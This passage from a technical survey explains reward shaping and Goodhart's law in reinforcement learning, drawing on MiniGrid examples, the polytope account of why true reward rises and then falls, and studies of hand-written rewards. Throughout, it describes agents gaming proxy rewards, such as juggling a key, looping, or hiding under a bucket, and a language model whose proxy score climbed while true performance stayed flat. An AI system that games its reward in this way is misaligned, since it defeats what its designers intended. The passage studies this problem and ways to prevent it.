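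A bonus that isn't potential-based can still leave the best policy of a particular task unchanged. The result against such bonuses in the lecture notes *Inverse RL* assumes that one may choose the transition rule freely, which a designer working on a particular grid-world cannot do. For example, the bonus of 0.2 per pickup changes the best policy in DoorKey when finishing earns 1. If finishing earned 100, the 20-step solution would be worth about 80 and the loop would still be worth 10, so finishing at once would remain the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. But to use such a task-specific result, a designer needs to know a good deal about the task's transitions and best returns, and a designer who knows that much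 may not need a shaping reward. Potential-based shaping is useful because it is safe without that knowledge.

Designers sometimes want to reward an action, such as toggling in front of a door, instead of a state, but this is harder. As Forbes and colleagues recount, in 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan let the potential depend on the action, but the agent then has to add the potential back to its value estimates when choosing actions. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any ordinary bonus into such a potential, but in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues proved that the method preserves the best choice only for the first action of an episode. Forbes and colleagues have extended the telescoping argument to bonuses for novelty.

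### Endings, time limits and missing discounts

The theorem depends on details that are easy to get wrong in code. The most important is that the potential must be zero when the episode ends, because otherwise the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. Grześ gives an example in which an agent can end the episode in either of two states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the bonus, entering the first state earns 1000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the state with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes any discount factor likely to be used.

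Grześ had earlier suggested giving no bonus on the last step of an episode. That fails because the second-to-last states can differ in potential just as the final states can. The fix is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode stops. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping.

Under this rule, an agent can receive a bonus for stepping into lava without any change to the best policy. In LavaGap, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, and ignore discounting. An agent that starts 8 cells away and walks to within 3 cells of the goal has received a bonus of 5. If it then steps into lava, the episode ends, the potential rises from −3 to 0, and the agent receives another 3. An agent that reaches the goal also receives a total bonus of 8, so the task reward decides which outcome is better. The timing is still a drawback, because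 an untrained agent that stumbles into lava receives the rest of its bonus in one step.

A time limit also ends an episode, so whatever state the agent is in when time runs out becomes a final state, and Grześ's rule applies to it. Suppose a DoorKey designer gives a potential of 1 for having picked up the key and another 1 for having the door open, and resets the potential to zero at the goal but not when time runs out. With a limit of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, an agent that opens the door and then waits keeps 2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.73. An agent that finishes in 20 steps keeps none of the bonus and earns a discounted task reward of 0.68, so waiting is the better policy. With the default limit of 640 steps, the same mistake is harmless because the waiting agent keeps only 0.003.

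Designers also leave out the discount factor. In their work on the effective horizon, Laidlaw and colleagues shaped MiniGrid tasks with three potentials:

- minus the number of moves to the nearest goal, ignoring obstacles
- the number of open doors
- the number of objects that the agent has picked up at least once

They used whichever of these applied to a task, and also combined the potentials for doors and pickups where both applied. The bonus was Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which has the right form for γ = 1, the value in their theory. But they trained PPO and DQN on MiniGrid with γ = 0.99. The difference can be written as

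Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is a proper potential-based bonus. The rest is direct shaping, which pays 1% of the potential at every step.

Leaving a one per cent discount out of the shaping bonus can change whether the agent should finish. Suppose the designer uses the DoorKey potential that reaches 2 once the key and the door are dealt with, and correctly resets it to zero at every kind of ending, but omits the discount. Reaching the goal on the 20th step then brings a penalty of 2 and a reward of 0.97, a net loss of about 0.85 after discounting. If the agent waits in the doorway until step 640, discounting shrinks the penalty to about 0.003, so it should never go to the goal. With the discount factor in place, each step of waiting would have brought a penalty of 0.02, and these penalties would have added up to as much as the penalty at the goal.

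Laidlaw and colleagues mention no exception for final states, so their agents would have kept the potential at the goal and had no such reason to wait. Because their shaping bonus left out the discount, the 1999 guarantee did not strictly cover the rewards on which PPO and DQN trained. This does not undermine their result, since the experiment measured how shaping changed learning time, not whether it preserved the best policy.

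### One-time bonuses

A simpler way to stop the key loop is to give the bonus only for the first pickup. The agent's total bonus then cannot exceed 0.2, however often it drops the key. Many designers would choose this fix first because it needs only a record of whether the agent has already picked up the key, not a potential function.

The agent keeps a one-time bonus when the episode ends, so the bonus can change which route is best. For example, an agent might be able to reach the goal in 10 steps directly, or in 20 steps if it first fetches a key it doesn't need. With γ = 0.99 and the default limit, the direct route is worth 0.90. The longer route is worth 0.80 from the task plus about 0.18 for the key, or 0.98 in total, so the best policy is to fetch the useless key. This cannot happen in the standard DoorKey task, because every successful route includes the key. One-time bonuses are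 therefore fairly safe when they reward steps the agent cannot avoid, and less safe when they reward steps that are often useful but not required.

Laidlaw and colleagues' potential for pickups acts as a one-time bonus for each object. It counts the objects picked up at least once, which can never fall, so an agent gains 1 for each new object and never loses it unless something resets the potential. The potential for doors behaves similarly as long as the agent leaves them open. In a task with several doors, opening one that leads nowhere useful adds 1, while a ten-step detour to reach it reduces the discounted task reward by only about a tenth, plus any deduction the reward formula makes for the extra steps. The best policy may then be to open every nearby door before going to the goal.

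Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, compared several added rewards in 8×8 worlds built on MiniGrid. In one task the agent had to pick up an axe and catch a deer, and in another it had to take wood and metal from other workers and combine them into an axe. Training was a single long life without resets. Every agent earned 100 each time it completed the task, and the added rewards were as follows:

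| Type of reward | What the designers added |
|---|---|
| Distance-based | 1 for picking up a resource, and −0.01 × distance to the next subgoal |
| One-time | 1 for the first pickup of a resource, and −100 for dropping it |
| Subgoal | 1 for picking up a resource |

They combined the subgoal reward with what they call environment shaping, which makes the training world easier at first. For example, they placed resources near the agent or added deer that walked towards it. They also tried environment shaping with only the reward of 100. They did ten training runs per method and tested each trained agent on 100 unmodified versions of its task. Agents trained with environment shaping did better on every task than those trained with distance-based or one-time rewards.

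The paper uses recordings of single episodes to show what went wrong. An agent trained with the distance-based reward walked to the axe and then to the deer without interacting with either. One trained with the one-time reward picked up the axe and then stood still. Another picked up the metal, then kept dropping it and picking it up again until its 100 steps ran out, although only the first pickup earned a reward.

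Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute these failures to bias from reward shaping, which they warn can substantially alter the optimal policy. These particular agents seem to have failed for a different reason. Catching a deer earned 100 points, and neither standing still with an axe nor hovering near one earned anything comparable. Juggling the metal would have lost 100 points per drop. Comparing the agents' reward with the reward for the intended behaviour shows that they failed to learn the task and did not game the reward. The added rewards probably still contributed. An agent that has an axe, has never caught a deer and loses 100 points for dropping things has good reason to stand still. The axe-building task also requires the agent to drop one resource onto another, and if the penalty applied to that drop too, it would have cancelled the reward for the axe.

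### What the theorem leaves to the designer

A potential-based bonus preserves the ranking of policies even when that ranking is wrong. In DeepMind's tomato world, the agent earns more reward by putting a bucket over its head than by watering the plants, and adding any potential-based bonus would not change that.

In the boat race, such a bonus cannot break the tie between driving laps and going back and forth. A lap ends where it began, so the potential gains nothing over the lap, as with the key loop. The theorem rules out a net bonus for a loop even when the loop is the intended behaviour, as it is here. A designer who wants to reward laps therefore needs another kind of bonus, or a state that also records how many laps the agent has driven.

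The theorem also does not cover how quickly the agent will learn. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but uses the potential to set its initial Q-values. For a broad class of policies, the two learners also behave the same way. The bonus therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are good, which can speed up learning if the guess is good and can slow it if the guess is bad. The proof covers several algorithms that learn Q-values, but it does not automatically extend to PPO.

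The ideal Φ is the best return obtainable from each state. Klassen notes that with this Φ, the best achievable return including the bonus is zero everywhere, which makes learning easy. The agent then only has to look one step ahead, because every mistake immediately lowers its reward. A designer who knew this function would already have solved the task, so in practice designers approximate it.

Ng, Harada and Russell did this in a grid where each step cost 1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time, and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the number of cells to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the remaining cost. In a harder version the agent had to visit four numbered flags in order before the goal. There the potential was

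Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags visited so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed for the whole trip. An agent that had collected two flags would thus have a potential of −t/2. According to Forbes and colleagues, potentials of this kind made the agent learn faster.

Distance is a much worse guess in DoorKey, because the goal is behind a wall and Laidlaw and colleagues' distance ignores obstacles. An agent that follows it walks up to the wall and stays there, and loses some of its bonus if it goes back for the key. If the bonus is potential-based, fetching the key is still the best policy, but the agent may need more practice to discover it than it would with no bonus. When Co-Reyes and colleagues added walls to the axe-building task, agents given their distance-based reward got stuck in corners, while agents given the one-time reward kept moving around the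 grid. That distance reward was not potential-based, so the experiment shows only that distance is a poor guide among walls.

Some algorithms, such as R-max, need a further condition. R-max explores by assuming that anything it hasn't tried enough times leads to the highest possible return. According to Grześ, Asmuth and colleagues argued that shaping preserves this optimism if every state's potential is at least the best return obtainable from that state. The distance potentials above do not always meet this condition. A designer could meet it by estimating that return generously, but the agent would then explore more.

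### Learning before the first success

Sparse rewards make all of these faults more dangerous. Until an agent first reaches the goal, the task reward is zero in every episode, so the agent learns from the bonus alone. If every pickup earns 0.2, the best policy under the bonus alone is to pick up and drop the key repeatedly, and a random agent will find the key long before it reaches the goal. As the agent gets better at repeating pickups, it tries other actions less often and becomes less likely to ever open the door.

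For the same reason, even a bonus too small to change the best policy can prevent an agent from finding that policy. Suppose each pickup earns 0.001, so that the loop is worth only 0.05. Finishing is clearly better, but an agent that has never finished cannot know that, and 0.05 is more than it has earned from anything else. In a task with frequent rewards, the agent would soon learn that it could earn more outside the loop.

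A potential-based bonus avoids this trap. If the task reward is zero, every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀), so the agent gains nothing by looping or staying in one place. For the same reason, an agent with perfectly accurate estimates would get no guidance from the bonus, since every action would look equally good. The bonus helps only while the agent's estimates are inaccurate. Wiewiora showed that the potential acts as a set of initial estimates, which experience without task reward gradually reduces to zero. If the goal is very far away, this guidance may disappear before the agent gets there.

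Changing the training world avoids the problem because it leaves the reward unchanged. In Co-Reyes and colleagues' axe-building task, an agent acting at random took 908 steps on average to reach its first reward. When workers tended to walk towards the agent, the average was 407 steps, although both figures varied widely between runs.

Co-Reyes and colleagues explain the advantage of practising one stage at a time with a rough calculation for hunting. If the task has k stages, and each takes about H correct actions chosen from A possible ones, an agent needs about Aᵏᴴ attempts to find the whole sequence by luck. A training world that lets it practise each stage separately reduces this to about k × Aᴴ. The designer must be able to rearrange the world during training, which is easy in MiniGrid and often impossible elsewhere. The agent can also learn to rely on help that later disappears, so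 Co-Reyes and colleagues gradually withdrew the help and tested every agent without it.

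## Why the true score can rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised

Almost every proxy is hackable. During training, the true score often improves for a while and then declines, while the proxy keeps rising. This is a case of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured the effect in language models trained against a learned scorer. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) provides the main explanation for small worlds, tracing the decline to the shape of the set of policies.

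### Policies as points in a polytope

A policy's occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each pair of a state and an action:

μ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For example, if an agent turns left in a certain cell on steps 0 and 2 and never again, and γ = 0.99, that entry is 1 + 0.98 = 1.98. The return is a complicated function of the action probabilities, because an early choice affects which states the agent meets later. But it is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so moving a given distance in a given direction always changes the return by the same amount.

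An agent can't achieve every list of frequencies. It can't open a door more often than it stands in front of one. Formally, no frequency can be negative, and every state s′ must satisfy

Σ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × μ(s, a)

where the left-hand sum runs over the actions in s′, the right-hand sum runs over all states and actions, and p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. In words, the agent acts in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there, with arrivals discounted by one step.

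These conditions are all linear, so the achievable measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each corner corresponds to a policy with no randomness. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S × (A − 1) dimensions. An 8×8 grid with five actions gives 256 dimensions and up to 5⁶⁴ corners, but two states with two actions give only two dimensions, so the polytope can be drawn on a page. On each face, some frequency is zero because the agent never takes a certain action in a certain state. Once training reaches a face, it cannot reduce that frequency any further.

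A reward function is a direction in this space, and the best policies are the points furthest in that direction. At least one of these points is always a corner.

The account assumes that the agent sees the whole state. A MiniGrid agent with a 7×7 view and no memory cannot act differently in situations that look identical to it. It can therefore reach only part of the polytope, and that part may not have flat faces.

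### The angle between two rewards

Karwowski and colleagues measure how far a proxy is from the true reward by the angle between their directions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023) that numerical distance would be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates a large distance but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Two reward functions with very small values and opposite signs are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

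Karwowski and colleagues project both rewards onto the space that the polytope occupies before measuring the angle between them. This removes the part of each reward that does not affect the ranking of policies, which consists of exactly the potential-based bonuses. A correct potential-based bonus therefore leaves the angle at zero. Two rewards have an angle of zero if and only if they rank all policies in the same order.

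The angle belongs to a family of measures for which Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the worst loss that optimising the wrong reward can cause. All of these measures depend on the transition rule as well as the rewards, so the same two reward functions can be close in one layout and far apart in another.

### A worked example with a plant and a tap

A hypothetical world has two cells, one with a plant that the agent can water or ignore, and one with a tap that it can leave running or shut off. After every step, the agent lands in either cell with equal probability, whatever it did. Watering the plant adds 2 to the true score, and leaving the tap running subtracts 1. The designer's proxy rewards the flow of water, so it gives 2 for watering and 1 for a running tap.

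Let x be the share of visits to the plant on which the agent waters it, and y the share of visits to the tap on which the agent leaves it running. The agent can choose x and y independently, so the polytope is a square. Apart from a constant factor,

true return = 2x − y

proxy return = 2x + y

and the angle between the two rewards is 53°. An untrained agent acts at random, which puts it at the centre of the square, where x and y are both 0.5 and the true return is 0.5. Suppose that training always moves in the direction in which the proxy return rises fastest, a procedure called steepest ascent:

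1. The point moves two units to the right for each unit up. The true return gains more from the extra watering than it loses from the running tap, so it rises along with the proxy.
2. The point reaches the right-hand side of the square at x = 1 and y = 0.75. The agent now always waters the plant, and the true return is 1.25.
3. Since x cannot increase any further, the only way to raise the proxy is to leave the tap running more often. The path turns and follows the side upwards until y = 1, and the true return falls to 1.

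The proxy return rises steadily, from 1.5 to 2.75 to 3. An agent that always waters the plant and always shuts the tap would get the highest possible true return, 2, but the optimisation path never comes close to that policy.

How the true return changes depends on how bad a running tap really is. In the table below, the proxy and the path stay the same while the true value of a running tap changes.

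| True value of a running tap | Angle between rewards | True return at the start | When the path meets the side | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0° | 1.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
| −1 | 53° | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| −3 | 83° | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |
| −6 | 98° | −2 | −2.5 | −4 |

If the angle is below 90° and the path starts inside the polytope, the true return must rise at first, whereas above 90° it falls immediately. When the penalty for a running tap is 3, training first improves the agent and then makes it worse than an untrained one. When the penalty is 1, the fully trained agent is still better than the untrained one. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' proposed definition, with random behaviour as the base policy, that agent is not reward hacking, even though the designer would have done better to stop training sooner.

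In a larger polytope the path meets many faces and changes direction at each one, and the true return may start to fall at any of these turns. It can fall along a face only if the angle between the true reward and the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face. In the tap world that second angle is 27°. The condition isn't sufficient, since a true reward that values the running tap much more than the proxy does is also more than 27° from the proxy, yet its return never falls.

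Karwowski and colleagues proved that under steepest ascent, the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases along the path. Late in training, the path therefore runs almost at right angles to the proxy's direction, where even a small disagreement between the proxy and true rewards can make a step lower the true return. This makes a decline more likely as optimisation continues.

The published version of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar example with two states, a true reward and two proxies. One proxy is the average of the true reward and the other proxy, so it is closer to the true reward. (The text describes the angles the wrong way round, as the reward tables show.) Training on the more distant proxy made the true score rise and then fall, because the best policy for that proxy was at a different corner.

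Real algorithms only approximate steepest ascent. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions rather than their frequencies, so its path may bend in different places. Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms to follow a roughly similar path, but didn't test this with PPO.

### How often the true return fell in random problems

To estimate how common such declines are, Karwowski and colleagues computed policies for thousands of small problems. They used value iteration, which calculates good policies directly from the transition rule, so no agent had to explore. To vary how hard the calculation optimised the proxy, they used two methods, both controlled by a number α:

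- The first method adds α times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are, to the proxy reward.
- The second method chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the best return obtainable after that action.

A very large α gives random behaviour under both methods, and an α near zero gives the best policy for the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues define the optimisation pressure as λ = e^(−α), which runs from 0 to 1. In the tap world, the two methods happen to produce the same policies. As the pressure increases, the true return rises from 0.5 to a peak of about 1.09 at α = 0.6 and then falls towards 1. The peak is lower than under steepest ascent because the agent starts leaving the tap running before it has fully learned to water the plant.

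The experiment covered four kinds of problem:

- **Grid-worlds** from 2×2 to 14×14, with two opposite corners that end the episode.
- **Cliff** grids from 2×2 to 9×9, where an agent next to the cliff has a 50% chance of slipping over the edge when it moves.
- **Random problems** with 2 to 512 states and random transition probabilities.
- **Trees** in which each action leads down a branch. Half the final branches end the episode and the rest lead back to the root.

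For each problem, the researchers drew two reward functions at random, R₀ and R₁. Final states usually paid between 0 and 1, and other states cost up to 1, or up to 5 for falling off the cliff. In one variant of the grid-world, the cells along a random route between the corners cost nothing. They then set a random share of the values to zero, between 10% and 90%, to make the rewards sparse. R₀ served as the true reward, and ten mixtures served as proxies:

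R_t = (1 − t) × R₀ + t × R₁

with t between 0 and 1. They also varied the discount factor between 0.5 and 0.99.

To compare results across problems, they scaled the true return so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. They measured the decline as the highest true return at any pressure minus the true return at full pressure. The decline was above zero in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

This figure comes from randomly generated rewards, mixed to degrees the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how often a designer's proxy will fail. People who write a reward usually check it against some obvious cases, which should make it better than a random mixture. But they also make systematic mistakes, such as rewarding something the agent can repeat forever, and random mixtures rarely resemble those. One reader, commenting on the blog post that accompanied the paper, called random reward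 selection an "extremely dubious assumption" and noted that it makes declines the general case, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. Karwowski and colleagues allowed for this by mixing the rewards, which gave them a range of smaller angles. The percentage also depends on the problems chosen, more than a third of which had random transitions.

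In addition, the 19.3% includes declines of any size, and most were small. In follow-up experiments on random problems, the fitted average decline was roughly 3% of the possible range or less. These experiments varied one property at a time:

| Property | Correlation with the size of the decline |
|---|---|
| Angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.07 |
| Sparsity setting | −0.09 |
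| Number of actions | −0.06 |
| Number of states | −0.01 (not significant) |

The angle between the proxy and the true reward mattered most, as the geometry predicts, and the true return also peaked at a higher optimisation pressure when that angle was smaller. Agents with a higher discount factor γ had slightly larger declines. The fitted average decline rose from 0.3% of the range for γ near 0 to 1% for γ near 1.

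The direction of the sparsity effect is unclear. In the main experiment, the sparsity setting is the share of rewards set to zero, so sparser rewards went with smaller declines. But the follow-up experiments use a standard setting of 1, which would delete every reward. If the setting is instead the share of rewards kept, sparser rewards went with larger declines. The correlation is weak in either case. It also has little bearing on MiniGrid, because the difficulty there is that an agent rarely finds the one rewarded state, which value iteration finds automatically.

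### Stopping before the decline

If a designer knows roughly how far the proxy is from the true reward, they can stop training before any decline begins. Suppose the true reward is known to lie within an angle θ of the proxy, and let ψ be the angle between the proxy and the next step of training. In the worst case the true reward is on the opposite side of the proxy from the step, so the angle between the step and the true reward is ψ + θ. The step lowers the true return if that sum exceeds 90°, which is the same as

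cos ψ < sin θ

The designer can calculate cos ψ without knowing the true reward. It equals the gain in proxy return divided by the distance moved and by the length of the projected proxy reward, written ‖R‖. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved between occupancy measures) < sin θ × ‖R‖

The left-hand side never increases under steepest ascent, so once a step fails this test, all later steps would fail it too. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any policy along the path. The pseudocode in their paper has the inequality reversed, so the theorem is the correct guide for implementing the rule.

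In the tap world, ‖R‖ is √5, or 2.24, so with θ = 53° the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24 = 1.79. The first stretch of the path gains 2.24 per unit of distance and the second gains only 1, so the rule stops training at the side of the square, where the true return peaks. If the designer were sure that θ was below 27°, the threshold would be less than 1 and training would continue to the corner. That would be safe, because no reward that close to the proxy penalises a running tap.

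When Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule to their random problems, it prevented every decline, but it also gave up a lot of true reward. The losses with the entropy method were as follows, and the other method gave similar ones:

| Problem | Average true reward lost | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid-world with a free route | 41% | 36% |
| Grid-world | 29% | 21% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
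| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

Much of this loss comes from runs in which the true return would never have fallen. But the rule often lost substantial true reward even when it prevented a decline. In those runs, the fitted loss was about 39% for very small declines and reached zero only when the decline was about 21% of the range. Most declines were far smaller than that, so stopping usually lost more true reward than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule only where avoiding a decline is essential.

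The rule limits learning because it stops as soon as *any* reward within the angle θ would suffer. If the designer knows only that θ is below 90°, the rule will usually stop when the path meets its first face, that is, once the agent has eliminated a single action in a single state. In a grid with hundreds of dimensions, the agent may have learned very little by then. Another commenter on the blog post guessed that the rule would stop "so early as to be useless", giving the example of a video-game character that never gets past the first pit. A tighter bound on θ would help, but designers rarely have one.

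The researchers generated both rewards in their experiments, so they could calculate the angle between them. Someone who uses a proxy because they can't write down the true reward has to estimate the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest doing this from the training data of a learned reward, or from expensive expert judgements. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the true return may fall as far as it would have without the rule. The designer also has to estimate occupancy measures by running the policy many times, which is slow and noisy in a large world.

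Designers who work with MiniGrid can usually take the easier option of measuring the agent's success rate regularly on held-out layouts and keeping the version that scored best. A bound on the angle is useful mainly when no such evaluation signal is available.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises early stopping in general because it limits the gain from training without distinguishing reward the agent earned from reward it gamed. Karwowski and colleagues address a similar worry by having the designer respond when the stopping rule triggers by collecting more information about the true reward, improving the proxy and resuming training. They proved that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward if the bound on the angle shrinks towards zero as the proxy improves, but they did not test the procedure experimentally.

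### Proxies that look close

John Wentworth, commenting on the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that the paper misses the central problem. If a proxy were within ε of the true value everywhere, optimising it would give a result within 2ε of the best possible. In his view, real cases go wrong because the proxy approximates the true value well only for familiar behaviour. He mentions a British bounty on dead snakes, which worked until people began to farm snakes.

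One of the paper's researchers replied that such a proxy would not be close to the true reward when measured by the angle. The angle gives equal weight to all combinations of state and action, including those that hardly ever occur. A designer who checks a proxy against typical behaviour may therefore think it is very accurate when the angle is large. This answers the objection mathematically, but it makes the stopping rule harder to use, because a designer's impression of the proxy is a poor guide to θ.

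Laidlaw and colleagues test the correlation between proxy and true reward only on what a base policy visits, which is closer to what a designer can check. For example, a bonus for picking up the key in DoorKey correlates well with success among agents that pick up the key once and then finish the task. The correlation disappears once an agent learns to drop the key and pick it up again.

A small angle doesn't guarantee safety under full optimisation either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an endless task with three states. The agent starts in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and then returns to the common state for a long time. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the agent spends 100 steps in the common state on each round. A round then takes 102 steps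 and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the designer rewards the intermediate state with 5, because it leads to the goal. Under this proxy, completing a round earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The best policy under the proxy therefore never reaches the goal, and it earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result. The angle between the two rewards is only about 3°. Because the agent can visit the goal only rarely, the polytope is almost flat, and tilting the reward very slightly moves the best point to another corner.

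According to Marklund and colleagues, this can happen when the agent cannot visit a highly rewarded state often but can stay in, or return to, a state on the way to it. DoorKey with a bonus for every pickup is similar, because reaching the goal ends the episode but the agent can pick up the key repeatedly.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, an agent that fully optimises a fixed proxy does worse than one that acts without any knowledge of the world or the goal. The key condition is that the proxy contains too little information about what the designer wants. Under the same conditions, an agent with suitably limited abilities produces valuable results. The true score again rises and then falls, but with the agent's capability rather than training time. The result is purely theoretical, and it is not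 yet known how much information a proxy for a real task would need.

The true score does not always fall. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on selecting the candidate with the highest proxy score. Stronger selection remains useful if very high true values are more common than very large errors in the proxy. In the polytope account, more than 80% of the random problems showed no fall in the true return.

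### Bad optima, flat scores and goals the agent never finds

A proxy can have a bad optimum without producing a visible rise and fall. The rewards and the world alone determine whether a proxy's best policy is bad, so this is fixed before training begins, but a decline in the true return depends on the path that training takes. In the three-state task, the proxy's optimum is the worst possible policy, but steepest ascent from random behaviour would still improve the true return at first because the angle is so small. If the angle is above 90°, as when the penalty for a running tap is 6, the true return falls from the beginning and the designer should not train on that proxy.

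The true score can also stay flat while the proxy climbs. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports such a case in a language model trained on legal reasoning. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training. In the second half, it averaged 1.02 while the true reward averaged 0.03. This pattern is consistent with an angle close to 90° between the two rewards. Stopping early would not have helped, because the true reward had no peak.

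In sparse-reward grid-worlds, the score can also stay flat, often because the agent has learned to collect a bonus before it has ever reached the goal, for example by juggling the key in DoorKey. The polytope account doesn't cover this, because steepest ascent uses rewards that the agent has never encountered. An experimenter can't tell from a flat success rate whether the bonus made juggling the best policy or kept the agent from finding a better one, and needs a scripted solution for comparison. In both cases, no earlier version of the agent was any better, so the designer has to change the reward or help the agent to explore.

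## How experts misdesign rewards by hand

Most designers arrive at a reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. To find out how well the method works, they tested thousands of rewards in a small grid-world and then watched 30 people design their own.

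### The Hungry-Thirsty task

The world is a 4×4 or 6×6 grid with some internal walls. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water is in another. The agent has 200 steps, and on each step it can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. The true metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The best policy is to go to the water and drink when thirsty, and otherwise to go to the food and keep eating.

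A designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The true metric is itself a reward of this form, [0, 0, 1, 1].

The task comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which searched 3,240 such rewards for the one that kept a Q-learning agent fed most often over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Rewarding the agent only for being fed did very poorly. The best reward was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5], which makes being both hungry and thirsty slightly worse than being only hungry. The size of that difference mattered a great deal. Agents did best when it was about 0.04, and some other rewards made water so attractive that the agent seldom ate.

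### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues suspected that trial and error produces rewards that are tuned to whatever algorithm the designer happens to be using. They call a combination of algorithm, settings and environment a learning context. A reward r₁ is *overfitted* to a context D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse in D₁ but better over a wider range of contexts D:

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

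where M is the average true metric of agents trained with that reward.

They let each of the four numbers take nine values between −1 and 1 and removed those that obviously favoured staying hungry at the water, leaving 5,196 rewards. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes and counted the steps without hunger over all of training. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. Training neural networks on so many rewards would have taken too long, so they compared algorithms on 107 rewards that participants in their later study had written.

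The table gives the rank correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The learning rate is the size of each update to the agent's estimates, and DDQN is a neural-network version of Q-learning.

| What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
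| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 0.13 |
| PPO to DDQN | −0.04 |
| A2C to DDQN | −0.01 |
| DDQN to Q-learning | −0.06 |
| A2C to Q-learning | −0.08 |

Knowing which rewards work well in one setting is therefore almost no help in predicting which will work in another. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] is an extreme case. Over 5,000 episodes, agents trained on it with DDQN spent an average of 232,055 steps without hunger, or 46 per episode. Agents trained on it with A2C managed 107 steps in total. Luck probably exaggerated this gap, because Booth and colleagues had picked the reward for the gap's size. When they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the gap was still large, with averages of about 28 steps per episode for DDQN and 3 for A2C.

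The correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. Averages over ten runs are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even when the underlying rankings agree. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best, so a reward may fail at a new discount factor because the task itself has changed. But changing the learning rate or the algorithm doesn't change which policy is best, and those correlations are nearly as low.

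### What 30 people wrote in an hour

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All of them had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. They worked in a programming notebook and talked aloud. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with the 6×6 grid, so the other 18 used the 4×4 grid.

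Every available algorithm could learn from the true metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], so nobody needed to add anything to it. Even so, 97% of the participants shaped the reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

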